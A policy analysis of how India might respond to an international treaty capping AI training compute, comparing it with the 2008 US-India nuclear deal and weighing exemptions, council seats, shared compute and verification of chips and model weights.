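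Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) includes a draft treaty for a joint international project to build AGI, meaning AI about as capable as people. Waslekar's laboratory would also pool resources, but for scientific research.

eva b, writing on the online forum LessWrong, presents a draft agreement for middle powers, countries that matter internationally but are not superpowers. These countries have little control over whether a superpower builds superintelligence safely. If they simply side with one, they have to hope that it respects their sovereignty once it can overpower everyone else. The draft therefore proposes a coalition to deter anyone from building superintelligence, including the United States and China.

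India would be a natural founding member of a coalition of middle powers, which would not start with two privileged states. But India would have to threaten the country that supplies its chips and best models. The proposal is designed to work alongside rules like those in Articles IV to IX of MIRI's draft, including its training limits and research bans. Article IV gives American and Chinese inspectors their power over training runs, so the coalition would have to rewrite it.

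| Proposal | What it would forbid India | What inspectors could see | What India would get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waslekar, 2025 | Training above 10²⁸ FLOP | Unspecified audits | A shared laboratory and a regional training centre |
| Waslekar and colleagues, 2026 | Models with certain dangerous abilities | Indian officials would review all models, including foreign ones | Influence over foreign suppliers |
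| Scher and colleagues, 2025 | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP and some AI and chip research | All large groups of chips, plus code and data for medium-sized runs | Presumed approval for chip purchases |
| Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025 | Nothing | Nothing | Shared models and data, computing credits and patent pools |

### What falling training costs do to a cap

Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, which would make a fixed cap three times looser each year. At that rate, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP a little over four years from now would match one that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today (3⁴·² ≈ 100). Waslekar's cap would become about 59,000 times looser over the ten years of his agreement (3¹⁰).

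Progress may now be faster than that. Kaplan thinks most of the recent growth in what models can do has come from better algorithms. If the compute needed fell sixfold each year, the four years would shrink to about two and a half.

To hold AI abilities steady at the slower rate, regulators would have to cut the cap by two-thirds every year and monitor ever smaller groups of chips. MIRI's threshold of 16 H100s would fall to about five after one year, two after two years and less than one after three. Inspections would start with large data centres but soon extend to ordinary Indian universities. Scher and colleagues want to restrict research largely to avoid this.

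backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on LessWrong, argued that Anthropic's figures are bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring compute, because smaller, unmonitored clusters may soon be enough to train dangerous models. That day may be some way off, since a run of 10²⁶ FLOP still needs a site large enough for inspectors to find. But the trend favours an early agreement, and one whose limits can change.

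Another option is to limit ability more directly. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that AI companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how poorly a model predicts text before its later training. A company would not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. More efficient training would not loosen such a limit. But Kaplan points out that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems.

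A loss limit set at today's frontier would suit India better than a low compute cap. The leading developers would have to stop at that level, while Indian developers could use as much compute as they needed to catch up. But Pachocki proposed the limit as a commitment by individual companies, and India has no part in setting it.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) instead proposes limiting the share of a company's compute that goes to making AI more capable, and having auditors check the company's records. In its example, the share falls from 66 per cent to 20 per cent. If the 20 per cent limit applied to whole countries, India could use 7,600 of its 38,000 chips for this research and the United States 170,000 of its 850,000. Both would slow down, but the American advantage would stay at 22 to one. The paper also considers covering only frontier companies, which would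 leave Indian developers free to catch up.

### Would a freeze lock in the leaders' advantage?

A cap at the size of today's largest training runs would not stop India from building a model of the same size. But its developers have less experience, so they would get less from the same compute and India would still be behind. If their methods were two years behind and efficiency improved threefold a year, they would get only a ninth as much. They could close that gap by learning from published research, provided the treaty did not restrict it.

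A cap below today's level would favour the leaders much more if they could keep their existing models. Scher and colleagues estimate that by mid-2025 developers had already trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Their draft lets owners keep using these models and train them a little further, but bars anyone from building new ones of that size. India would have no such models, so the same rule would affect it differently from the leaders, as in the test-ban talks.

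The disadvantage would be smaller than the nuclear one, because many of the large models are open-weight. Indian companies could download DeepSeek-R1, trained with about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and continue to use it, but they could not download Anthropic's or OpenAI's best models. The leaders would also have to stop building larger models, so the gap would neither widen nor close. Scher and colleagues accept that the United States would lose its technological lead.

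How long the gap lasted would depend mostly on the research rules. If research continued openly, Indian developers could match today's 10²⁶ models in about four years while staying under a 10²⁴ cap. If the research ban worked, the gap could last as long as the agreement, which Scher and colleagues say might be decades. Indian negotiators might therefore have more reason to contest the research ban than the cap.

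They could also ask the leaders to give something up. Scher and colleagues cite the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty as a precedent for setting limits below what countries already have. That treaty required the naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships, but the AI draft does not require anyone to delete a model. India could demand deletion, but a model is a set of files that its owner can copy and hide, so deletion would be much harder to verify than the scrapping of battleships.

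## Where the nuclear comparison holds and where it fails

Many draft AI treaties borrow from nuclear arms control, and so does the idea that India might accept limits in return for access. But India had wanted its nuclear exception for about thirty years before an American president offered one. Whether India could get a similar exception for AI depends partly on why the United States changed its position.

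### Why Washington made the offer

The most common explanation for the US nuclear deal with India is China. *Faulty Promises* (Perkovich, 2005) lists six premises behind the American plan, starting with the need to mobilise countries on China's periphery to balance its power. A stronger India, including a stronger Indian nuclear arsenal, would help. The *Los Angeles Times* article "In Deal With India, Bush Has Eye on China" (2006) likewise described the White House as risking ground on non-proliferation to gain a counterweight to China.

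Tellis (2006), in *U.S.-India Atomic Energy Cooperation*, denied to the Senate that the nuclear deal was meant to contain China, calling containment "neither feasible nor necessary". He was asking senators to approve the deal, and many Indian politicians would have hated to hear that their country was joining an American front against China. Tellis (2023), however, linked the deal's basic premise, that Washington should treat India's weapons programme as unique, to strengthening India in the competition with China.

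Other motives came from the wars that followed the attacks of September 2001. Warburg (2012), in *Nonproliferation Policy Crossroads*, found from interviews with participants that Bush wanted allies in South Asia while his positions in Iraq and Afghanistan were losing support. Washington had also promised fighter planes to Pakistan and needed something to offer India. Bush would ask Rice about the India talks even at meetings on other subjects. One American negotiator complained that the Indians were getting 99 per cent of what they wanted and still pushing for 100.

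Business mattered more in Congress than in the White House. According to Warburg, lobbyists spoke of 27,000 American jobs and $150 billion in sales. Rice (2006), in *The U.S.-India Civilian Nuclear Cooperation Agreement*, gave senators a lower estimate of 13,000 to 20,000 jobs, most of them indirect. She put jobs fourth and non-proliferation last among five benefits.

President Bill Clinton's government had tried to cap, reduce and eventually eliminate India's nuclear weapons programme, but India's 1998 tests made that policy look hopeless. Tellis argued that the American pressure had provoked the tests. Clinton's negotiator, Strobe Talbott, then failed to achieve the main American non-proliferation aims in long talks with Jaswant Singh, according to The Diplomat's *Behind the Scenes of US Nuclear Diplomacy With India* (2024). Rice told the Senate that her side had raised a freeze or cap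 on India's arsenal and that India would never accept one unilaterally.

Pakistan also tested in 1998 but got no such offer. American officials justified the difference by pointing out that India had not exported weapons technology, whereas the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan had helped Iran and North Korea. India's record as an importer was much worse. It made its 1974 device with a Canadian reactor and American heavy water, both supplied for peaceful use. Warburg calls this the most egregious abuse of peaceful nuclear assistance.

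The main change before the 2005 offer was at the State Department, where Rice took over that January. India already had the bomb, the export record and a growing economy under Clinton, and Bush was already worried about China and terrorism in his first term, so these factors don't explain the timing. Tellis wrote later that year that the accord would never have happened without Rice and two of her officials, Philip Zelikow and Nicholas Burns, and that its timing was partly "an accident of history". He had worked with them and may have given them too much credit. But Perkovich, who criticised the terms, also describes a handful of officials who kept others from reviewing the plan because they expected reviewers to weaken it.

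Scholars disagree about how much each cause mattered. Carranza finds two theories most convincing: defensive realism, in which states mainly seek security, and social constructivism, in which ideas and identities shape what states want. Mistry emphasises domestic politics, which impeded the deal and might have prevented it. In *When Strategic Optimism and Nonproliferation Collide*, a review of Mistry's book, Levine (2015) notes that the regional party that rescued Singh's government in 2008 did so because it needed electoral help in Uttar Pradesh. The deal used as a comparison for AI therefore depended partly on luck.

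### The same motives in 2026

The United States and India both remain extremely wary of China, and AI is one of the more promising areas for cooperation between them, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *India After the Liberal Order* (2026). Washington therefore has a reason to supply India with chips and models, but much less reason to make India accept limits in return, since a restrained India would be a weaker counterweight to China.

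China would also have a larger role. In 2008 it only had to let India's waiver through. The United States would need China as a founding partner in any serious AI treaty, and would then have to persuade it to approve special terms for India. The American desire to strengthen India as a rival to China did most to produce the nuclear exception, but it would make an AI exception harder to get.

Presidential effort is also missing. Trump opposes global AI rules, and his protectionism and closer ties with Pakistan have unsettled Indian leaders, as the Council on Foreign Relations reports. American favours to Pakistan helped India in 2005 because diplomats wanted to compensate India for them. Such favours could help India again, but only under a president who wanted a treaty.

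Commercial interest is stronger now than in the nuclear case, because American technology companies have already announced large data centres in India, while the reactor makers only hoped for future sales. The technology companies would probably lobby for India to keep getting chips, though they might also lobby against the limits. India's record on chip exports seems adequate so far, since Washington left it off its November list of diversion risks.

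### What India could withhold

By 2005 India had built nuclear weapons that other states could not remove or ignore. It has no frontier AI model, so a treaty's founders would lose little today if India refused to sign. Its large market, skilled engineers and data-centre sites could give it some leverage, but of a different kind from nuclear weapons.

India's market gives it influence over companies, which then have to influence their governments. That worked in 2008, when American firms lobbied Congress for the nuclear deal, but it did not prevent the shutdown of June 2026.

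India's engineers matter most if a treaty restricts research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers securing the algorithms and data that AI research organisations hold today, and cites the American "born secret" doctrine, under which information about designing nuclear weapons is classified as soon as it exists. Washington could apply such a rule to American laboratories, but could not easily enforce it on engineers in Bengaluru without Indian police and courts. The Indian government, however, does not control these engineers as it controlled its bomb, because many work for foreign companies and they can emigrate.

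Data-centre sites come closest to giving India the leverage it had with its reactors, because inspectors need India's permission to enter its territory. That leverage is small while the sites are empty. It would grow once they held hundreds of thousands of working chips, then shrink if suppliers stopped replacing the chips. India might therefore get better terms in a few years than it could now, provided foreign companies build what they have promised.

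Levine wrote that the nuclear deal could lead other states to believe that every country which builds an arsenal will eventually be accepted. An Indian government that believed this might try to train a large model before any treaty's cut-off date, which is a worry for anyone who wants limits. The expense is a strong deterrent now, but that deterrent will weaken as training costs fall.

### Access is worth what India would lose

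The 2008 deal ended a three-decade embargo on India that covered much more than reactors. Tellis says the embargo kept India from getting important technologies with no strategic use, because suppliers feared they might eventually help its nuclear programmes. India therefore gained a great deal from being allowed to buy what had been banned.

Permission to buy AI chips would be worth far less to India than permission to import nuclear goods was, because India can already buy chips. Suppose access is worth V to India, and the probability of being denied it is p outside a treaty and q inside one. The offer is then worth (p − q) × V. For most nuclear imports before 2008, p was close to 1. If India saw a 10 per cent chance of being denied chips outside a treaty and a 5 per cent chance inside, the offer would be worth a twentieth of V. If the treaty let China veto chip shipments to members, q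 could be larger than p and India would be better off refusing.

The June shutdown raised p for the most capable models. American officials then gave India an assurance meant to lower it again. Each such assurance is good for relations between the two countries, but it leaves a future treaty with less to offer India.

The founders could raise p deliberately. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" under which only states with certified regulation of frontier AI could import advanced chips. Belfield notes that each dual-use good controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group has between six and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. A cut-off would therefore be easier to organise than the nuclear one was, especially if China joined and India could not buy Chinese chips instead.

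Belfield's plan assumes that developers will keep needing far more compute, perhaps 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP for the largest run in 2030. He says his scenarios would be much less compelling if algorithms improved significantly, and the much smaller runs behind most of Anthropic's 2026 models suggest that they have. India would still be worse off without the newest chips, but it could do more with its old ones than Belfield assumed.

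A threat also has political drawbacks. Rice and Tellis both argued that decades of denying India nuclear technology failed to stop its weapons programme. An AI treaty that began by threatening India's chip supply would give Indian advocates of self-reliance their best argument. The threat might still work, because chips are harder to make at home than a bomb was, but the government would struggle to explain to Parliament why it had signed under pressure.

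Recognition is another benefit that depends on few countries having it. Carter (2006) writes in *Assessing the India Deal* that Bush fulfilled India's thirty-year quest for acceptance as a sixth "legitimate" nuclear power. AI has no such class, so a treaty could offer India that kind of status only by first creating a privileged group, which is what India disliked about the NPT.

### Uranium, chips and weights

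Uranium is a convenient thing to promise because a buyer can store enough to keep its reactors running through a long embargo. An Indian 220-megawatt reactor uses roughly 40 tonnes of natural uranium a year, so the 5,000 tonnes that Kazakhstan agreed to supply in 2015 could run three of them for about 40 years.

Chips lose their value much faster than nuclear fuel. Cloud companies usually write off AI servers after five or six years. If new chips double in performance every two years, a chip that has spent ten years in a warehouse does one thirty-second of the work of a new one. Better algorithms would partly make up for this. A reserve of old chips would let India keep doing what it can already do, such as running a model that finds software flaws, but it would not let India keep up with countries that have new chips.

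A model's weights, its trained parameters, are easy to store. At two bytes each, 500 billion of them take up about a terabyte, which fits on one ordinary drive. But suppliers would hesitate to provide a copy to be held in India because they could not switch it off.

| | Uranium | AI chips | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can inspectors count it? | Yes, by weight and radiation | Yes at large sites, but small groups are easy to hide | No, copying leaves the original unchanged |
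| How long is it useful? | Almost indefinitely | Several years | Indefinitely, but newer models overtake it |
| Can a buyer keep a reserve? | For a reactor's lifetime | For a few years | One copy is enough |
| Can a supplier take it back? | In principle | In principle | No, because the buyer may have kept a copy |

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) compares making AI models to enriching uranium, because both depend on an input that is hard to produce and that governments might control. It also finds no obvious nuclear parallel to releasing model weights. A stolen bomb design is often of little use without plutonium or enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. But someone who steals weights has the finished model and needs only enough chips to run it, far fewer than it took to train.

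Speed is the harder problem for inspectors. The IAEA aims to detect a diversion of nuclear material within one month to a year, depending on how close the material is to being usable in a weapon. India's national computing pool could in principle break MIRI's training limit in less than a day. An inspector who counted the chips every month would find all of them present but would not learn how they had been used since the last count. Inspectors would need continuous records or physical restrictions on the chips. Scher and colleagues, for example, suggest limiting how fast chips can exchange data, which would allow a finished model to run but make training difficult.

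Some nuclear verification methods carry over to AI. The IAEA checks that a nuclear plant matches its design, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests doing the same for data centres to make sure they have no hidden rooms full of chips. It also warns that developers are getting better at spreading training over many small sites. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) concludes that hardware-based checks could be about as manageable as nuclear ones if governments prepare the methods in advance. But these checks apply to chips, so they offer little help once model weights have spread.

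Withdrawal would also work differently. Nuclear suppliers can ask for their fuel and equipment back, but asking for model weights back would achieve little because India could keep copies. Suppliers would therefore have to decide beforehand whether they could accept India keeping the weights. Chips would give suppliers more control after a withdrawal, since India would need new ones within a few years. India, however, would worry that suppliers could cut it off each time it needed replacements.

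### Can India keep military computing closed?

India's 2006 separation plan classified reactors one by one as civilian or military, and safeguards applied to the fuel from a reactor listed as civilian wherever it went. India could draw up a similar list of data centres, but computing work moves easily between them. An army can rent chips in a commercial data centre over a network, and a company's customer service model can also summarise intelligence reports.

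Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that training clusters are large and visible. But the same cluster may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes, so an inspector who checks whether a training run broke a limit may also learn how quickly the country can mobilise its computing power and which sites support its armed forces. Nuclear inspections carried less of this risk because reactors have few uses, and inspecting one reveals little about the rest of a country's military.

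*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends keeping AI data centres away from sensitive military facilities, so that inspections expose fewer secrets. India could easily adopt such a rule for sites that companies have not yet built. But separating the buildings would not show that nobody was using civilian chips for forbidden military work. India would also have to allow checks on the jobs those chips ran. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses devices attached to chips that might block certain kinds of training data, such as dangerous biological data. It calls a device that detects military use and locks the chip more speculative. India's military would presumably not want such a device in its drones.

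Facilities closed to inspection are the bigger difficulty. Other governments could tolerate eight uninspected reactors because India already had nuclear weapons and the deal was not meant to remove them. An AI treaty would be meant to stop anyone from training a dangerous model, so a large uninspected data centre could defeat its purpose.

A treaty might be able to exempt a small military site from inspection. A site with 1,000 H100s, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would need 29 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP but about eight years to reach 10²⁶. A treaty with a cap of 10²⁶ could therefore allow India 1,000 uninspected chips with little risk for now, while one with MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ could not. Other members would still have to find out whether the site held 1,000 chips or 10,000, and even 10,000 would draw only about 14 megawatts, less than many factories use. The allowance would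 also have to shrink as algorithms improved, so the Indian army would have to keep giving up chips.

Foreign ownership makes part of the separation between civilian and military sites easier. The Indian state owned the reactors it kept closed to inspectors in 2006, but foreign companies will own many of the largest data centres. India would lose little military secrecy by listing these as civilian, much as it lost little by listing reactors that needed imported fuel. The owners might object, however. An American company would worry about Chinese inspectors seeing how it trains its models. Washington would probably support the company, so India's supplier could end up opposing inspections that India was happy to accept.

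### The case against nuclear models

*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2025) argues that the whole comparison misleads policymakers. AI has uses throughout the economy, while nuclear technology has few. It has no input like plutonium that a group of suppliers can reliably withhold. AI also becomes more useful as it improves, whereas a country either has nuclear weapons or does not. Horowitz and Kahn call the nuclear regime an export cartel, which works only if its members control something others cannot get elsewhere. They would rather build on bodies that set standards, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization.

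Their point about inputs is the easiest to answer. They cite the smuggling of Nvidia chips into China and expect Chinese companies to learn to make good chips. Nuclear controls leaked too, as Khan's customers showed, but still slowed countries down. Chinese chip-making would undermine an American cartel, but it would strengthen a joint one if China joined the treaty.

The other two points are harder to dismiss, and they matter more for India. AI has so many uses that a government that denied India chips would harm its banks and hospitals as well as its army, and India would resist accordingly. Second-best AI is also still useful, so India can get much of what it needs from models anyone can download. Horowitz and Kahn allow that superintelligence, which they call an unproven concept, might give its creator a lasting advantage. If governments came to expect such an advantage, AI would look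 more like nuclear weapons, and both the case for limits and India's reluctance to accept them would grow.

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that many do not depend on the two technologies being very similar. Nuclear history gives them concepts such as deterrence, examples of failure to avoid, and evidence that governments have seriously considered radical plans. One was the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put dangerous nuclear activities under an international authority. Research that Hatz reviews concludes that the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. India could object on similar grounds to an AI treaty that let the leading countries keep their models.

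Hatz selected works that already used the analogy, so she was likely to find uses for it. Her reply also leaves much of Horowitz and Kahn's argument unrefuted, because negotiators can learn a lot from a comparison even if it is a poor model for an institution.

### What carries over from 2008

The nuclear comparison holds best for the exchange of inspection for supply. The nuclear version binds India far more tightly than its suppliers, but an AI version could be fairer because chips are short-lived. India could open each data centre to inspectors as the chips for it arrived, and inspections could end when those chips were retired, so neither side would be bound for much longer than the other.

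The nuclear comparison also holds for India's role as a trustworthy recipient. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) calls for states to cooperate in keeping chips and model weights from rogue actors, as nuclear powers did with fissile material. India could promise to guard against chip smuggling and the theft of weights, just as it promised not to spread enrichment technology. It has its own reasons to do this, because criminals and hostile neighbours often attack its computer systems.

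The lifetime fuel reserve and the large military sector closed to inspectors do not carry over from the nuclear deal to AI. Lifting a ban would matter little unless one were already in place. An exception for India alone also looks doubtful with China in the negotiations.

China's participation in an AI treaty could remove one of India's old objections. Rice told the Senate in 2006 that India would not accept what amounted to an arms control agreement unless it included countries such as China and Pakistan. The nuclear deal could not meet that condition, so it did not limit India's arsenal. An AI treaty founded by the United States and China would restrain China from the start, and if Pakistan also joined, the treaty would limit both of India's rivals.

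## Comparing an exemption, a seat and shared compute

A treaty that restrained both China and Pakistan would benefit India, but India would get most of that benefit even without signing. To get India to sign, the treaty's founders would probably have to add something that only members receive. They could offer a status exemption (easier rules for India than for others), a seat in rule-making, or shared compute (an assured supply of computing power).

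No government has offered India an exemption, a seat or shared compute. The table sets out nine hypothetical versions of these offers, assuming that the United States and China establish the treaty.

| Offer | A workable version | Who could grant it | Could they take it back? | Who might object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip purchases | A yearly quota for ten years, with automatic licences | The United States and its chip-making allies | Yes, for future deliveries | China, if it could not buy the same chips |
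| Hours on an international cluster | A tenth of the time, in long blocks | The states that pay for it and host it | Yes, at once | Other developing countries |
| Hosting a cluster | A treaty-owned site under Indian data law | The funders, with American chip licences | Partly, by not replacing old chips | Gulf states that want to host it |
| A council place | A permanent seat with one vote | Both founders | Only by amending the treaty | Brazil, Japan, Pakistan |
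| A veto over amendments | A veto over changes to India's own duties and benefits | Both founders | Only with India's consent | States that want a uniform cap |
| A share of inspectors | A tenth of the posts, and every inspection report | Both founders | Yes, through staffing decisions | China |
| A higher cap | A limit at the size of the leaders' largest past runs | All members | By amendment | States under the lower cap |
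| A later start date | Four extra years, under that same ceiling | All members | By amendment, though it also ends by itself | States that get no delay |
| Recognition as a leading AI state | A place on a list in the treaty | Both founders | By amendment | Britain, France, South Korea |

### Shared compute

A chip quota has to define whose purchases count. Indian companies import perhaps 25,000 high-end chips a year, so a quota of 100,000 a year would be generous if it were reserved for them. If foreign companies' purchases in India also counted, a single one-gigawatt data centre, which can hold about 700,000 chips, could use up seven years of the quota. India would want a quota for Indian buyers only, covering the newest chips on sale. It would also want each licence to take effect after, say, 60 days unless the supplier's government produced evidence of smuggling.

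An American promise would cover most of this, because American companies design most of the chips. But the supply chain also depends on companies in Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, as Belfield points out, so a full guarantee would need promises from their governments too.

Suppliers can stop future deliveries, and they may one day be able to disable chips they have already sold. Belfield describes a co-processor that would slow or stop a chip unless it kept receiving a signed certificate. The founders might like this because it would help them enforce a cap without relying only on inspectors. But a foreign government could then switch off chips India had paid for, and Indian officials were already complaining about abrupt cut-offs in June 2026.

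India might find a reciprocal version easier to accept. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) mentions proposals under which members would hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure, and any of them could halt development by withholding its key. India would then have the same power over American and Chinese clusters as the United States and China had over India's, but it is hard to imagine either superpower agreeing to that.

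Hours on an international cluster would be easier to grant and much easier to withdraw. If the cluster had 100,000 H100s and India got a tenth of the time, it would receive about 88 million GPU-hours a year, more than nine times what the IndiaAI Mission had approved for its 237 projects by August 2026. If India took its share in one block, it would have the whole cluster for 36 days, enough for a training run of about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The same hours in small pieces would be far less useful, since much of India's own pool is already idle and could run small jobs.

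Researchers have proposed shared institutions like this for several years. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggested a "Frontier AI Collaborative" that would acquire or develop AI systems and distribute them, with membership as a possible reward for accepting stricter rules. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposed a joint laboratory through which states outside the race could influence AI development. It argued that states would have strong reasons to join even without access to the laboratory's internal research. India may disagree, because it would give up its own frontier ambitions for a laboratory whose best work it could not see.

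Computing power may also be the wrong thing to share. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Clare, Manning and Dennis distinguish between sharing resources, access and profits. Chips and cluster hours are resources, but India spent seven months in 2026 pursuing access to a finished model. A shared cluster would be more attractive to India if India could also use its hours there to run the other members' best models.

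Hosting the cluster would give India the most control. The supercomputer that the Emirati company G42 is setting up in India, under Indian data rules, is a small example. According to Joshi, the Indian and Emirati governments formalised that deal when Modi visited Abu Dhabi in May 2026. A treaty cluster would be much bigger, and its funders would worry that India might one day take it over. The need to replace the chips within a few years would give them some protection.

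Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of AI Benefit Sharing* raises the broader objection that when the United States shares benefits to strengthen its own position, it may concentrate power further and leave poorer countries with little autonomy or leverage. This applies most strongly to hours on a foreign-run cluster, which the operator could cut off overnight, and less to a site in India.

Whichever version the negotiators chose, they would need to specify quantities and dates. The benefit-sharing article in Miotti and Wasil's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* only commits the parties to "collaborate in good-faith" on measures to distribute benefits. A country could provide nothing for years without clearly breaking that promise.

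### A seat in rule-making

The founders could give India a council seat without giving up any chips. The IAEA is a close precedent, since its statute reserves board seats for countries advanced in nuclear technology, and India has regularly held one. An AI council could reserve seats for countries with large computing capacity or many AI engineers. India would probably qualify now because of its engineers, and later because of its computing capacity, once foreign companies have built their data centres there.

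A veto over all amendments would be much harder to grant. If algorithms keep improving, the members will have to lower the cap often, and a single government could block each cut. They could avoid annual votes by agreeing on a formula at the start, such as a cut of two-thirds a year. India would bargain over the formula once and then hold a narrower veto, over changes that affected only its own duties and benefits. But nobody knows how fast algorithms will improve, so the council would need some way to correct a bad formula.

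Finke's proposal shows why India might want influence early. He recommends a fixed period of restrictions, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing them. A state that joined at the start would be accepting those conditions before they were written. A vote in that organisation might be worth more to India than a vote in the body that enforced the cap. Finke also considers letting a council of experts decide when AI development is safe, but warns that governments would see this as a limit on their sovereignty. India probably would, since it wants governments to appoint such experts and the experts to decide by consensus.

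Supplying a share of the inspectors would give India information about China that it could not easily get otherwise. But neither country would want the other's inspectors in its data centres. IAEA agreements let a country refuse particular inspectors, and both would surely want the same right here. They might settle for inspectors from third countries and equal access to the reports.

The founders could not easily abolish a seat written into the treaty, but they could make it unimportant. If Washington and Beijing settled every threshold in private before bringing it to the council for approval, India's vote would change little. India could reduce this risk by asking for the right to see proposals early and put its own on the agenda.

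Neither founder looks eager to grant India a seat. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios argued against subjecting AI to "bureaucracies and centralized control", according to Lokmat Times (2026). China already has its own AI organisation, which India declined to join, and it has held up India's membership of the Nuclear Suppliers Group for a decade.

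### A status exemption

A higher cap would give India room to catch up, but foreign companies might move their largest training runs to India to use it. The treaty would have to reserve the higher cap for Indian-controlled developers, which would be difficult because an American company could fund an Indian start-up, supply its staff and license the finished model. Inspectors would have to trace ownership and contracts as well as count chips.

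A later start date has the same problem for a shorter time. If the leaders stopped in 2028 and India could train without limit until 2032, someone in India might pass them. This could happen even if the founders capped India's runs at the size of the largest run completed before the treaty began, because efficiency would keep improving and a run of that size in 2032 would produce a better model than the leaders had built in 2028. If efficiency tripled each year, the cap would have to fall by a factor of 81 over the four years to keep the best possible model at the same level.

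Recognition as a leading AI state would involve no such danger, because it needn't permit any training, but it might be worth little. The NPT gave the five recognised nuclear powers legal privileges as well as a title, and Indian critics would soon ask what the AI title allowed India to do. Britain, France and South Korea could each argue that they had a better claim to it.

India would also find it awkward to ask for recognition and a delay at the same time. It would point to its high place in international AI rankings to get recognition, but to get a delay it would have to say that it was too far behind to follow everyone else's timetable.

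### Who else would ask for the same terms

An exemption that named India would lead other countries to ask why they were left out. After India received its nuclear waiver, Pakistan asked for the same treatment, and it would very likely do so again. Pakistan might have more support this time, because China would be a founder of the treaty and Amitabh Mattoo writes in Business Standard's *The G2 illusion* (2026) that the White House has embraced Pakistan while imposing tariffs on India.

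Brazil could make a different complaint. It ended a secret military nuclear programme and joined the NPT in 1998, while India stayed out and got an exception. If India also got special terms on AI, Brazilian officials could reasonably conclude that holding out gets a country more than cooperating does.

The Gulf states could back their claims with money and data centres. Belfield expects the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia to resent losing access to advanced chips. The Emirates and Qatar signed the American-led San Francisco Declaration along with India, according to Open Magazine's *India Joins US-Led Declaration to Secure AI Supply Chains Amid China Competition* (2026), so Washington would struggle to argue that the Gulf states deserved less trust than India.

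These are predictions, since no AI exemption exists yet. But each of these governments would have an obvious reason to object to one.

Written criteria could avoid much of this, because a country that failed them would know what it had to change. Oxford's *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* links technology transfer to preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities and sets out what poorer countries need in place first. A treaty could similarly allow a later start to any country that had a working AI regulator, declared its large clusters, accepted inspections and had no record of chip smuggling. To qualify, Pakistan would have to let inspectors into its data centres, which India should welcome.

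Choosing the numbers would still be difficult. The treaty could, for example, give a delay to countries with little computing power per person. On the chip counts used earlier, India's national pool is about 27 chips per million people, compared with 79 for China and 2,500 for the United States. A threshold of 100 would let China delay too. A threshold of 50 would cover India but not China, but if chips in foreign-owned data centres counted, a single gigawatt site would add about 500 chips per million people and end India's exemption. To prevent that, the treaty would have to count only the chips that a country's own developers controlled.

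Someone also has to apply the criteria. If every member had to agree that India qualified, China could block India, as it has in the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The treaty could instead let a technical secretariat certify countries unless a large majority of members voted to stop it. The WTO similarly adopts its panels' rulings unless every member agrees to reject them.

This version would also fit better with what India says about equality. Indian diplomats can defend later deadlines for poorer countries because India has long supported "common but differentiated responsibilities", a principle in the 1992 UN climate convention under which all countries share a duty but richer ones do more. They would find it much harder to defend a permanent exemption for India alone while condemning a treaty for having two classes of state.

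### When joining would pay

A simple rule can compare these offers. India gains by joining if

C < qB + pL

Here C is the cost of the limits to India, B is the value of the promised benefit and q is the chance that India receives it. L is what India would lose if members excluded it from chips or models, and p is the chance of that exclusion. India should measure B and L from its present position to avoid counting the same chips as both a benefit and an avoided loss. In the earlier comparison with nuclear imports, q was instead the chance that a member would still be denied access.

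As an invented example, let C = 10, B = 12, L = 15 and p = 0.2. If the promise has an even chance of coming true (q = 0.5), joining brings 0.5 × 12 + 0.2 × 15 = 9, which is less than C, so India should refuse. If q rises to 0.7 and the offer stays the same size, joining brings 8.4 + 3 = 11.4, and India should accept. The benefit of joining equals C at q ≈ 0.58.

The founders could get the same result by delivering part of the benefit early. If India received 40 per cent of B on signing and had an even chance of getting the rest, the benefit would be worth 4.8 + 3.6 = 8.4, the same as with q = 0.7. Early delivery suits hosting or a first batch of chips better than a promise of cluster hours.

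A right to suspend the limits could help even more. Suppose that, if the benefit failed to arrive, India could stop complying after bearing a fifth of the cost. With q = 0.5, its expected cost would fall to 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6. Even if suspension always exposed India to exclusion again, joining would still be worth 6 + 1.5 = 7.5. The founders would worry that India might invent a failure, so they would want an independent body to decide whether one had occurred. Much would also depend on how the right was worded, as India's experience with "corrective measures" in its nuclear safeguards agreement shows.

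Threats act on p, the other half of the rule. At q = 0.5, India would join if p rose above about 0.27. Belfield would let an excluded country regain access once it complied, which seems fair but weakens the threat. If India could enter later on the same terms, it would lose only a few years of chips by holding out for a better offer. The rule doesn't account for this because it compares joining with staying out for good. The Indian government could still reject an offer that satisfies the rule if it expects a better one next year.

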